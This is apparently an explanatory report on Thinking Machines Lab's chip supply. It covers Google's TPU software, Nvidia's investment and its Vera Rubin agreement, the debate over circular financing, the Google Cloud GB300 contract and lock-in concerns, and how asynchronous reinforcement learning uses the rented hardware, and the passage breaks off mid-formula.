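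To see how much existing software would work on TPUs, the engineers downloaded 4,315 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Of these, 2,968, or 69 per cent, ran. Another 289 needed operations that TorchTPU did not yet support, and 19 had bugs. The engineers attributed the other 1,039 failures to the test scripts, the computer systems or the models themselves. Excluding those, 91 per cent of the models ran, though a model that runs may still be slow.

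In April, Basile and colleagues still had to reduce the repeated compiling when input sizes change and show that performance holds up on a full pod. They also planned fuller support for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. TorchTPU does not remove the need for custom kernels. It can use kernels written in Pallas or JAX, but these are still specific to TPUs, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes. A lab with ordinary PyTorch code would benefit most, while one that depends on its own CUDA kernels would still have to rewrite a good deal of code.

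### How much demand there is for TPUs

Some observers see Google's Nvidia rentals as a sign that too few customers want TPUs. At its 2023 cloud conference, Google presented a new TPU and also brought Huang on stage to promote Nvidia's chips. In *Why Google Still Needs Nvidia; The AWS-OpenAI Marriage That Could Have Been*, Victor took this as an admission that many AI engineers preferred Nvidia. In April 2026, Huang told Patel that the growth in TPUs was "100% Anthropic". He argued that Anthropic had started using Google's and Amazon's chips because those companies invested in it early, when Nvidia could not afford to.

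Other cloud providers have shown little interest in TPUs. Executives at CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius told The Information in spring 2026 that they had no plans to offer them soon, and Boroditsky said 99 per cent of the demand at Nebius was for Nvidia's GPUs. That figure overstates Nvidia's lead in the wider market, because all three companies depend on Nvidia as a supplier and investor, and customers who want TPUs would normally go to Google first. Still, Google had tried to place TPUs with CoreWeave and another provider, Crusoe, and the talks largely failed.

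The evidence suggests that relatively few companies want TPUs, but it does not show that Google rents out Nvidia's chips because its own have failed. Google offered GPUs before TPUs and promised from the start to keep both. Anthropic's orders alone total several gigawatts, and early investment does not easily explain why it kept ordering more when it could also use Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. Kurian also named Citadel Securities, a trading firm, and the US Department of Energy as TPU users, though he gave no figures for their usage.

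On Alphabet's earnings call on 29 April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai named Thinking Machines among customers that benefit from TPUs. But a week earlier, Vahdat and Lohmeyer had written that Tinker ran on Google's Nvidia-based machines. The company may use TPUs for other work, or Pichai may have been speaking loosely about Google's AI infrastructure as a whole, so his remark is weak evidence that the lab had adopted TPUs.

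### Amazon and Microsoft

Like Google, Amazon designs its own AI chip, called Trainium, and rents out Nvidia's GPUs, mostly to outside customers, according to Huang. It also relies heavily on Anthropic for demand for Trainium. When Anthropic announced the million-TPU order, it still called Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner. The two companies are working on Project Rainier, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of Amazon's chips across several American data centres. Anthropic says that using TPUs, Trainium and GPUs lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient.

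Microsoft has depended more on Nvidia. It announced its own AI chip, Maia, only in 2023 and initially used it mainly for its own services, while its cloud customers mostly rented GPUs. In October 2024 it said it was the first cloud provider to run a server with Nvidia's GB200.

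## March 2026: Nvidia's investment and one-gigawatt agreement

Six weeks before it signed with Google, Thinking Machines made a much larger commitment to Nvidia's chips. On 10 March 2026, the two companies announced a multiyear partnership under which Thinking Machines will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. Vera Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell and combines a new GPU, Rubin, with a CPU called Vera. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) gave early 2027 as the target for deployment. The company plans to use the systems to train frontier models and to run services that customers can adapt to their needs. Training will take most of the capacity, according to *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal* (Hu, 2026).

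The companies also agreed to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes 'significant' investment in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines* (2026) points out that they did not specify whether they meant software or hardware. A serving system, however, is usually the software that divides users' requests among GPUs.

Nvidia also made what both companies called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines. This was in addition to its share of the 2025 seed round, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). Neither company disclosed the amount or the valuation. Axios reported that Thinking Machines had one product and about 120 employees at the time, up from 30 a year earlier. The company had been trying to raise money at a valuation of tens of billions of dollars. The forecasting company FutureSearch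 says those efforts had stalled by early 2026 while co-founders were leaving. Nvidia's money therefore probably came at a good time.

### What a gigawatt costs

Industry executives have told Reuters that a gigawatt of computing power can cost around $50 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave about the same figure in 2025 and attributed two-thirds of it to GPUs, which would be some $33 billion. (Nvidia announced Huang's resignation in November 2026.)

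The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt at only $35 billion, as *Investing.com* reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It started from the cost of one GB200 rack, with $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the building, power and cooling. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia's figure was higher because Nvidia was anticipating later, more expensive racks.

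Later figures from Nvidia support that reading. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimated in August 2026 that a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of machines. That is $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's equipment alone. Land and buildings would add to that, so $50 billion may be too low for Vera Rubin.

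The Financial Times valued the chip supply for Thinking Machines at tens of billions of dollars (The Next Web, 2026). If the bill were $50 billion, the lab's $2 billion seed round would cover 4 per cent of it.

### Who pays, who owns the machines and where they will stand

Neither company has explained how Thinking Machines will pay, and it is unclear whether the lab will buy or rent the hardware. SiliconANGLE reported that the lab would purchase it, while Axios wrote that the lab had "committed to use" it. The companies used the word "deploy", which could mean either. Buying would require tens of billions of dollars early on, while renting could spread the cost over several years.

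The location is also unknown. FutureSearch found no site, hosting partner or power contract for the project. Google is one possible host, since Google Cloud also planned to rent out Vera Rubin machines, but neither Google nor Thinking Machines has announced such an arrangement. FutureSearch also expected the machines to arrive in stages. It assumed that only part of the Vera Rubin capacity would be running by the end of 2028, and its median forecast for that date was about 0.74 gigawatts.

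Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI are a reason not to treat such an announcement as a firm order. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). Four months later Huang described the $100 billion as "never a commitment". When reporters asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said "it's up to OpenAI" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia ended up investing $30 billion.

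### Why the lab still needed machines in 2026

Even if they arrived on schedule, the first Vera Rubin machines were almost ten months away. Tinker's customers needed GPUs every day. The lab also had to train its own first model on other hardware, because it released that model in July 2026, about half a year before the target date for Vera Rubin.

The lab therefore needed machines that a provider had already installed and connected to power. Google had GB300 racks, from the generation just before Vera Rubin. Both generations use Nvidia's CUDA software, so most of the code the lab's engineers wrote for the rented machines would probably still be useful in 2027.

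### How a supplier's investment comes back as revenue

If Nvidia paid $1 billion for new shares in a lab, its revenue would not change, because it would only have exchanged cash for shares. The lab would then buy Nvidia's chips or rent them from a cloud provider that had bought them. Nvidia would record revenue when it sold the chips to the lab or the cloud provider.

If the lab spends the whole $1 billion on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia earns the 70 per cent margin that Huang described to Patel, the chips cost $300 million to make. Nvidia reports $1 billion of revenue and $700 million of gross profit. But its cash falls by $300 million, because it pays $1 billion for the shares and $300 million to make the chips, and receives $1 billion from the lab. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $300 million for shares priced at $1 billion. If the lab fails, the shares become worthless, but the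 revenue remains in Nvidia's past accounts.

Whether the investment inflates demand depends on what the lab would have done without it:

inflation = chips bought with the investment − chips bought without it

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab that buys $1 billion of its chips. If the lab had no other money, it would have bought nothing without the investment, so Nvidia's revenue overstates outside demand by the full $1 billion. If the lab also had $3 billion from its own customers, already planned to buy $1 billion of chips, and spent Nvidia's money on salaries, the revenue would not overstate demand at all. The two cases look identical in Nvidia's accounts, with $1 billion going out and $1 billion coming in. If the richer lab instead used some of the extra cash to raise its purchase to $1.4 billion, the revenue would overstate outside demand by $400 million.

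This assumes that Nvidia has chips to spare. If it can already sell every chip it makes, a lab that buys an extra $400 million worth takes them from another customer, and Nvidia's total sales do not change. The investment then changes who gets the chips, though it can still make the queue of buyers look longer.

Demand that Nvidia paid for can also turn out to be justified. If the lab funded only by Nvidia builds a service that earns $2 billion from the public, Nvidia will have financed a good customer early.

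### The case against circular financing

Thinking Machines is a small part of a larger dispute over Nvidia's investments in AI labs. By March 2026 Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Hu, and it has also backed Safe Superintelligence, another young lab. Critics call such deals circular because customers, investors and suppliers hold stakes in each other. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) says this could lead to "a messy collapse if something goes wrong".

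Critics mainly worry that these links concentrate losses. If a large lab failed, Nvidia would lose the value of its stake in the lab and the lab's future orders at the same time. Cloud providers that had bought chips for that lab would lose a customer and might order fewer chips. Gizmodo cites critics who fear that one failed deal could set off a chain reaction through the American economy.

One precedent is the late 1990s telecom boom, when the equipment maker Lucent lent money to customers such as Winstar, which used it to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. TechSpot's *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers* reports that the technology investor James Anderson told The Guardian that Nvidia's OpenAI deal was not quite the same but had "certain rhymes" with that period.

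The critic Ed Zitron goes further in *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)*, published on Where's Your Ed At. He argues that Nvidia gets the benefits of Lucent's method with less of the risk because it works through young cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN. Nvidia buys their shares, rents capacity from them and backs their leases. Banks and asset managers then lend these companies tens of billions of dollars to spend on Nvidia's GPUs.

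Central banks have raised some of the same concerns. The US Federal Reserve noted in a November 2026 report that GPU makers often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips used as loan collateral. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, these guarantees often accompany purchases of shares in the borrower, which makes the financing circular. The companies involved may therefore be much more exposed to a downturn than their reported debts suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven companies have grown faster than their debt. The same month, the European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The example above presents the same difficulty, because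 the accounts cannot show what a lab would have bought without the investment.

### How Nvidia and others reply

In November 2025 Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo denying that it invests in customers to inflate its revenue. The investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, both known for betting against companies they consider overvalued, were not convinced, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*.

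The dispute resumed in summer 2026 over the Ohio site. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 4.5 per cent on the morning of 27 July after news that it might support the financing. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion. OpenAI will lease the data centre for up to 20 years, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase, according to Fortune (2026).

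Nvidia rejected the charge of circular financing, saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It argues that the leading labs have customers and fast-growing revenue but are too young to get cheap long-term credit, and that it can help them because it is large and knows the market. It says its guarantee covers only certain parts of the rent and power bills and a promise about the site's remaining value, and that its exposure falls as OpenAI pays. If OpenAI left, Nvidia would expect to find another tenant because so many companies use its chips.

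The first part of this reply is weak because OpenAI, which will pay the lease, raised $30 billion of its money from Nvidia. The argument about finding another tenant is better, at least if only OpenAI got into trouble. That argument is much weaker if demand for AI fell everywhere, because other possible tenants would be cutting back too.

Nvidia's sales are a stronger defence. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $96.2 billion, according to Webull, more than double the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had spent all of Nvidia's $40 billion on its chips in those three months, that would not account for the full increase of about $49.5 billion. Nvidia says most of its business still comes from large cloud providers and other companies that can finance their own data centres. But the Ohio guarantee alone is larger than a quarter's revenue, so the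 risk from guarantees could grow faster than would be expected from its sales figures.

Morningstar thought Nvidia could use its influence to push extra GPUs onto OpenAI, for example to meet a quarterly sales target, but that it wasn't doing so, since such tactics usually hurt chipmakers. Nvidia has to pay for CoreWeave capacity that nobody else rents, so it would bear some of the cost itself.

### What changes when the lab rents from Google

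Thinking Machines' contract with Google is a weak example of circular financing. Google began offering GB300 machines in October 2025, more than four months before Nvidia announced its new investment. Google buys the machines for many customers and, unlike the young cloud companies that Zitron describes, does not need Nvidia's help to borrow. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending ran at an annual rate of more than $200 billion. Even if Thinking Machines paid Google $9 billion in a single year, that would be less than 5 per cent of that amount.

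Google also takes a risk that Nvidia avoids. If Thinking Machines stopped paying, Nvidia would keep the money from the racks it has sold to Google, but Google would have to find another customer for those racks. That would be easy during a shortage and harder in a slump.

The criticism is stronger when applied to how the lab pays Google. A contract worth several billion dollars exceeds the lab's entire seed round, so the lab depended on further investors. Press reports later linked Nvidia to its next funding round as well. If Nvidia's money helps pay Google, the rental contract is weaker evidence of demand from AI users than its size suggests.

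Nvidia's investment could also have influenced the lab's choice of chips. Google could have rented the lab TPUs, and AMD, another investor in the seed round, sells competing GPUs. But Thinking Machines may well have preferred Nvidia's chips anyway, for the same software reasons that many other labs keep using them.

The one-gigawatt agreement is closer to what the critics describe, because Nvidia is both an investor in the lab and the supplier of a very large order. But Nvidia's investment is unlikely to pay for much of that order. A $1 billion investment, for example, would cover only 3 per cent of $33 billion of GPUs. Most of the money would have to come from customers, lenders or other investors. Lenders might ask Nvidia for a guarantee like the one in Ohio, though Nvidia and Thinking Machines have not announced one.

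## 22 April 2026: the agreement with Google Cloud

At its annual Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas, Google Cloud announced a new agreement to give Thinking Machines, already a customer, the additional computing capacity it needed for 2026. The lab would use A4X Max virtual machines, which run on Nvidia's GB300 racks. These virtual machines are part of AI Hypercomputer, Google's name for the AI chips, networks, storage and software it sells together.

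### What the companies said

Google Cloud said the agreement was for research, platform development and frontier model training. "Platform" presumably means Tinker, which NVIDIA named as a use of the same machines. Google did not say how the capacity would be split. The split affects the lab's revenue because customers pay for Tinker as they use it, while a new model brings in nothing until the lab releases it.

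The announcement also covers the Google services the lab uses: Kubernetes Engine, Spanner, Cluster Director, Cloud Storage and Anywhere Cache. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud expands AI deal with Thinking Machines Lab*, wrote that the agreement gives the lab broader access to these services. But Google wrote only that the lab uses them "today", so they may not be part of the new contract.

The lab combines Cloud Storage and Spanner with a custom cache on its nodes, the individual computers in a cluster. According to Google, this lets training continue while the lab serves customers around the world. The cache probably helps because a node with its own copy of the data does not have to compete with thousands of others for the same files. Google also reported that in early tests the new machines doubled the lab's training and serving speed.

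Myle Ott, a founding researcher at Thinking Machines, said that Google Cloud "got us running at record speed with the reliability we demand". He also said that Google's services handle storage, start programs and repair faults automatically, so the team can concentrate on Tinker and reinforcement learning. The staff time saved matters because the company is so small.

Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI and computing infrastructure, praised the lab's research and Google's partnership with Nvidia. He also mentioned "flexible consumption models", or different ways for customers to pay, but did not say which one the lab had chosen. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with large data centres, said that as models grow and reinforcement learning becomes more complex, companies have to optimize the whole system. He said the GB300 racks improve "goodput", the useful work a cluster completes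 after time lost to faults and waiting.

All three men had a reason to praise the product, and none gave a figure an outsider could check. Murati is not quoted, although she and Huang both commented when Thinking Machines Lab announced its Nvidia partnership in March.

### The reported value

Google did not publish a price. The figure of "single-digit billions" comes from the technology news site TechCrunch. SiliconANGLE attributes it to one unnamed source who spoke to TechCrunch, while eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026) refers to "sources". Both repeat the same TechCrunch report, so neither independently confirms the figure.

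The range is also wide, from $1 billion to just under $10 billion, and could describe either a minimum or a maximum. A $9 billion contract would equal three quarters of the $12 billion valuation investors gave the company in July 2025.

### An earlier contract and another cloud

The lab had been a Google Cloud customer since 2025, so this was not its first cloud contract. It was at most the first whose approximate value became public.

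Google has not announced that the lab has priority access to Nvidia's newest chips, meaning a right to be served before other customers when machines run short. It called the lab "one of the first" customers to use GB300 racks, which only describes when the lab started. OpenAI was using the same type of machine by April. If the lab reserved a fixed number of machines, it would have something close to priority in practice, but only up to that number.

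Google did not claim to be the lab's only provider. SiliconANGLE wrote that the lab would move "some of its workloads" to A4X Max, though the rest might run on other Google machines. *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that the cloud provider Crusoe announced a contract in September 2026 worth $65 million a year to run models for the lab. The lab is therefore free to use at least one other cloud for inference. Google could still have exclusive rights to something narrower, such as training, but there is no sign of this.

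### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has disclosed the exact sum, the length of the contract, the number of chips or the location of the machines. Even an exact sum would be hard to interpret without the length. For example, a $5 billion contract would come to $2.5 billion a year over two years but $1 billion a year over five.

The length of the commitment also affects the hourly price. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, Google publicly offered a discount of about 56 per cent on certain GPU machines to customers who committed for three years. With that discount, the same money rents more than twice as many machine-hours. Large customers also negotiate privately, so the lab's actual discount could be quite different.

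The location of the racks matters because chips constantly exchange data during training. A thousand racks at one site could train a single model together, while the same racks spread across ten sites would be better suited to Tinker, which runs many smaller jobs.

It is also unclear whether Google owns any of the lab. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) does not name Google among the investors, but its list is incomplete. In September 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cited a report by The Information that the lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion. Nvidia would supply about half, leaving $2.5 billion to $3 billion for other investors.

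A Google stake in Thinking Machines Lab would make the rental contract look more like what FTC staff called circular spending. The staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In all three, the cloud provider invested in the lab, and the lab promised to spend a large part of the money on that provider's cloud. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

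One provider noted in an internal document that it risked little, because if its partner ran out of money, it could use or resell any machines it had built for that partner. But if Google owns no shares in Thinking Machines, it is only selling to a customer.

### Whether the contract ties the lab to Google

Renting chips together with a database, storage and repair software saves a small company a lot of work, but it can make leaving the provider expensive. Thinking Machines relies on both specialized computers and managed services, which are software that the provider runs for the customer. The FTC staff thought that changing providers could be especially slow and costly for labs that rely on these.

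Their main example was OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The staff found a change labelled "move to azure" in OpenAI's public code from December 2020 and concluded that the move was still going on 17 months after it began. This is thin evidence, because the change was to the code for GPT-2, by then an old model, and a company may well leave old code until last.

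For Thinking Machines, the data is probably the easiest part to move. The fees that providers charge for sending data out of their clouds, which FTC staff listed as a possible obstacle, are small for a lab of this kind. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take up roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes each. Sending them out would cost $3,000 at an assumed fee of 5 cents per gigabyte. Even ten petabytes, which leaves plenty of room for images, audio and saved models, would cost $500,000 and take a little over nine days to send at 100 gigabits a second.

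The metadata in Spanner is harder to move because it may change every second. If Spanner holds Tinker's records and work queue, the lab would have to either stop Tinker while copying the database or keep two databases exactly in sync during the move. Its engineers would also have to adapt and test every program that uses Spanner, since another database may handle simultaneous changes differently.

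Kubernetes Engine is somewhere in between. Kubernetes is free software, and other large cloud providers offer their own versions, so most of the lab's setup should carry over. But Cluster Director and Anywhere Cache are Google products, so to replace them the lab would have to learn another provider's tools or write its own, which is the work Ott was glad to avoid.

On the other hand, much of what the lab has built would move with it to another cloud. Because it rents Nvidia's chips, it would only have to change its cloud, whereas FTC staff pointed out that a lab using Amazon's or Google's own chips would have to change its chips too. Thinking Machines' joint work with Nvidia on training and serving systems should be useful wherever it rents Nvidia's machines. Tinker's customers might not notice a move, because their programs send requests to Thinking Machines, not Google.

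The lab can also reduce its dependence on Google without leaving, by running new work elsewhere. Inference is the easiest to separate, since a serving machine mainly needs a finished model's weights. Reinforcement learning is much harder to split between clouds because it requires repeated transfers of new weights.

The payment terms may tie the lab to Google more than the work of switching clouds does. If 50 engineers, each costing $1 million a year, needed a full year to rebuild the lab's systems on another cloud, the move would cost $50 million. If the lab had signed a five-year, $5 billion take-or-pay contract and left after two years, it would still owe Google $3 billion. The real terms may be much looser, but if they resemble those of other large contracts, the lab could move its systems long before its payment obligations ended.

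### What regulators have said

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the staff report, said in the FTC's press release that partnerships by big technology firms "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. The staff were more cautious, listing switching costs as something to watch and warning that their findings might not apply to other partnerships. They did not assess whether any company had broken the law. Their warning is relevant here because the partnerships they studied came with billions of dollars of investment from the cloud provider, and some had exclusivity terms. Thinking Machines' contract is not known to include either.

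The staff also worried that a provider with a stake in one lab might hold back computing power from others. Google owns part of Anthropic but still rents Nvidia's newest machines to Thinking Machines and OpenAI, so it is not shutting out Anthropic's competitors altogether. It could still favour Anthropic on price or delivery dates, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

Another concern was that providers learn about their customers' businesses. In at least one partnership, the contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. Google may have no such right to information from Thinking Machines, but it has to measure the lab's usage to bill for it. Google makes the competing Gemini models, and it could infer from a sudden rise in usage that the lab had begun a large training run.

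Two FTC commissioners supported publishing the report but wanted the section that raised these concerns left out. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

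He was right that the study was too narrow to show how much such contracts harm competition. But some of the section's technical points, such as the cost of rewriting software for a different make of chip, do not depend on how many contracts the FTC examines.

Ferguson now chairs the FTC, so the agency is unlikely to treat that section as its policy. His more recent comments in Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* concern a different issue. He doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit AI development.

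PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* (2026), based on an interview with two lawyers at Morgan Lewis, reports that American regulators are still interested in AI partnerships. It describes the FTC and the Justice Department as examining whether dominant companies use such deals to gain influence over young companies without buying them. One of the lawyers, Minna Naranjo, said that when competitors work together, a key question is whether a restriction is reasonably necessary for a legitimate benefit.

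Google and Thinking Machines both develop AI models, so that question could arise if their contract barred the lab from using other clouds. An ordinary reservation of machines, even a large one, would be much easier to defend, because the lab would get computing power it might not find elsewhere and could still rent more from Google's competitors.

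## The rented machines and why reinforcement learning needs them

The A4X Max machines that Thinking Machines rents have four GPUs each. Eighteen of them make up one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, and Google's network joins the racks into clusters of thousands of GPUs. Reinforcement learning uses both the GPUs and the network heavily, because it generates text, trains on it and repeatedly moves the model's weights from one group of GPUs to another.

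### The chip, the rack and the machine

The GPU in these racks, Blackwell Ultra, can carry out 15 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, 5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers and 2.5 quadrillion on 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis. Computing with shorter numbers is faster but less accurate. Labs commonly train with 16 or 8 bits and may use 4 when they run a finished model.

NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory for each GPU, while Google Cloud's *Accelerator optimized machines* lists 279, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure for usable memory. The GPU can read 8 terabytes a second from this memory. That speed limits how fast a model generates text, because the GPU has to read the weights again for every new token. If each token needed 200 gigabytes of weights, reading them would take 25 milliseconds, so the GPU could add at most 40 tokens a second to a single text.

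The GPU therefore works on many texts together and uses each reading for all of them. Every text in progress also needs memory for its KV cache, the stored results of the calculations on its earlier tokens, so a GPU with more memory can work on more texts at once.

The rack joins 72 of these GPUs and 36 Grace processors through NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection between chips. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, 0.9 in each direction, so the 72 GPUs together have about 130 terabytes a second, the figure Nvidia advertises for the rack. SiliconANGLE reported 130 terabits a second, which is eight times too low because a byte is eight bits. The units are easy to confuse because engineers usually measure NVLink in bytes and networks in bits.

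With NVLink, all 72 GPUs can work on one model almost as if they were a single chip with 20 terabytes of memory. The rack also has 17 terabytes of ordinary memory attached to the Grace processors, but the GPUs read it far more slowly than their own. Press reports often give the combined total of 37 terabytes. Each GPU can draw 1,400 watts, so the 72 can draw about 100 kilowatts, and Nvidia cools the rack with liquid.

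An A4X Max machine has four GPUs, two Grace processors, 960 gigabytes of ordinary memory and about 12 terabytes of fast local disk. Google calls these virtual machines in its announcement but lists A4X Max only as "bare metal" in its documentation. Bare metal means that customers use the server directly, without the Google control software that a virtual machine runs on. According to the documentation, customers must also reserve A4X Max capacity in advance, with discounts for long commitments. That fits the assumption that Thinking Machines has reserved a block of machines and does not rent them by the hour.

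### The network between the racks

Data leaves the rack through network cards. Each A4X Max machine has four Nvidia ConnectX-8 cards, one per GPU, and each card carries 800 gigabits a second, according to Google Cloud's *GPU network bandwidth*. The whole rack therefore has

18 machines × 4 cards × 800 gigabits = 57.6 terabits a second,

or 7.2 terabytes a second. Per GPU, this is 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, compared with 900 over NVLink. A GPU can send data to a neighbour in its own rack nine times as fast as to a GPU in another rack, so engineers try to keep the busiest exchanges inside the rack.

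Each machine also has two of Google's Titanium cards, which connect it to storage, other Google services and the internet at a combined 400 gigabits a second. Training data and saved files travel through these cards, so they do not take bandwidth from the traffic between GPUs.

On an ordinary network, the sender's processor copies the data into its own memory and packs it for the network, and the receiver's processor unpacks it and copies it again. The ConnectX cards avoid this work with remote direct memory access (RDMA). The sending card reads directly from its GPU's memory, and the receiving card writes directly into the other GPU's memory, without involving either machine's main processors. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) is the version that works on Ethernet, the most common type of data-centre network.

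Google arranges the cables in what it calls rails, which are separate networks that each link corresponding network ports on many machines. Each ConnectX-8 card connects to two rails of 400 gigabits a second, so the four cards connect to eight rails. A GPU can then reach the GPU in the same position in another rack through few switches. Data meant for a GPU in a different position can cross to that position over NVLink, which is much faster than going through the outside network.

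Jupiter is the data-centre network that connects the racks. Lohmeyer wrote in 2025 that Google had designed A4X Max to scale to tens of thousands of GPUs in "non-blocking" clusters. In a non-blocking network, all the machines can send data at full speed at the same time. He also said that A4X Max clusters could be twice as large as those of the older A4X.

### Reinforcement learning on separate groups of GPUs

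Tinker's customers run reinforcement learning as a simple loop of generating, scoring and training. A lab that trains a large model runs the same loop but does the generating and the training on separate groups of GPUs. Engineers call one complete attempt at a task a rollout.

In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) describe a small example in detail. They trained a Qwen model with 125 billion weights, plus a large lookup table, to fix software bugs. They used 32 Nvidia B200 GPUs, 24 to generate rollouts and eight to train the model.

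The generating GPUs kept 672 rollouts going at a time. In each one, the model read code, ran commands, looked at the results and edited files inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. A typical rollout had 29,000 tokens, and 1 in 100 had more than 108,000. At any moment, nearly a third of the rollouts were waiting for a command to finish.

A grader then scores each finished rollout. For software, the grader can be a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. If all the attempts at a task get the same score, none is better than average and there is nothing to learn from them. Yao and He's system discarded such groups, so it had to collect 1,393 rollouts on average to get about 1,026 useful ones.

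The eight training GPUs processed these useful rollouts, about 36 million tokens with padding, in 16 minutes. They then updated the weights and sent the new ones to the 24 generating GPUs, which paused to load them. The training GPUs were idle for a quarter of the 22.4-minute cycle because the next batch of rollouts was not ready, even though three quarters of all the GPUs were generating.

Generation commonly takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 50 to 80 per cent of the time in each step. The paper comes from Meituan, a Chinese technology company that trains its own models.

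### Synchronous and asynchronous training

The simplest schedule is synchronous. The generating GPUs finish a whole batch, and the training GPUs update the weights before the next batch starts. Every rollout comes from the newest weights, but most of the machines spend a lot of time idle.

Long rollouts make this worse. In the mathematics and coding tasks that Hu and colleagues studied, the longest 1 per cent of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. If a median rollout takes two minutes, the batch may take more than 20, with only a few GPUs busy for most of that time. Adding GPUs does not help much, because a model generates one token at a time. A lab cannot simply drop the long rollouts either, since they often contain the reasoning on the hardest problems.

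In asynchronous training, the generating GPUs keep generating while the others train. The idea is older than language models, and *GAC* (2026) traces it to A3C and IMPALA, two earlier systems that separated collecting experience from learning. For a language model, the difficulty is what to do with a half-finished rollout when new weights arrive. One method loads the new weights and continues the same text. The GPUs must then recalculate the KV cache for everything written so far, and the finished rollout contains text from two or more versions of the model.

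DORA, a system from Hu and colleagues, instead keeps the old weights on a few GPUs until the long rollouts finish, and moves the rest to the new version. As the old rollouts finish, it gathers the remaining ones on fewer machines and frees the others.

The comparison used a model with 32 billion weights. DORA processed 1.65 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training on 64 GPUs, and 2.12 times as many on 128. It processed only 1.17 times as many as the method that switches weights halfway on 64 GPUs, and 1.11 times as many on 128. Most of the benefit therefore came from not waiting, and a lab could get much of it with a simpler system. Meituan reports a gain of two to four times in its own large training runs, but there it compared DORA only with synchronous training.

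### The cost of outdated weights

The price of not waiting is that the model learns from rollouts that older versions of itself produced. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure this lag in updates and split it into two parts:

total lag = lag during generation + lag while waiting

Suppose a model writes the first half of a rollout with version 10 of the weights and the second half with version 11, and the trainer has reached version 12 when the rollout is complete. The lag during generation is 2 versions for the first half and 1 for the second, or 1.5 on average. If the rollout then waits in a queue until the trainer reaches version 15, the wait adds 3 versions, which brings the average lag to 4.5.

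In Li and colleagues' tests on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, a larger permitted lag slowed early learning, most clearly when rollouts could be up to eight updates old. Much of the lag was avoidable, because finished rollouts piled up faster than the trainer could use them. Their method discards some of the surplus, starting with rollouts that have waited a long time, but it is more likely to keep a long rollout if the newest model would still have written much the same text. It matched the results of synchronous training with 47.1 per cent less GPU time. After the same amount of time, its average score on six mathematics tests was 18.7 per cent higher than that of asynchronous training without the filter.

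Old weights can also ruin a training run. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied a common training method, GRPO, without any of the usual corrections for outdated rollouts. They varied the number of updates between weight transfers, S, and the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each update. Training stayed stable as long as the product of the two was below a limit:

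S × η < constant

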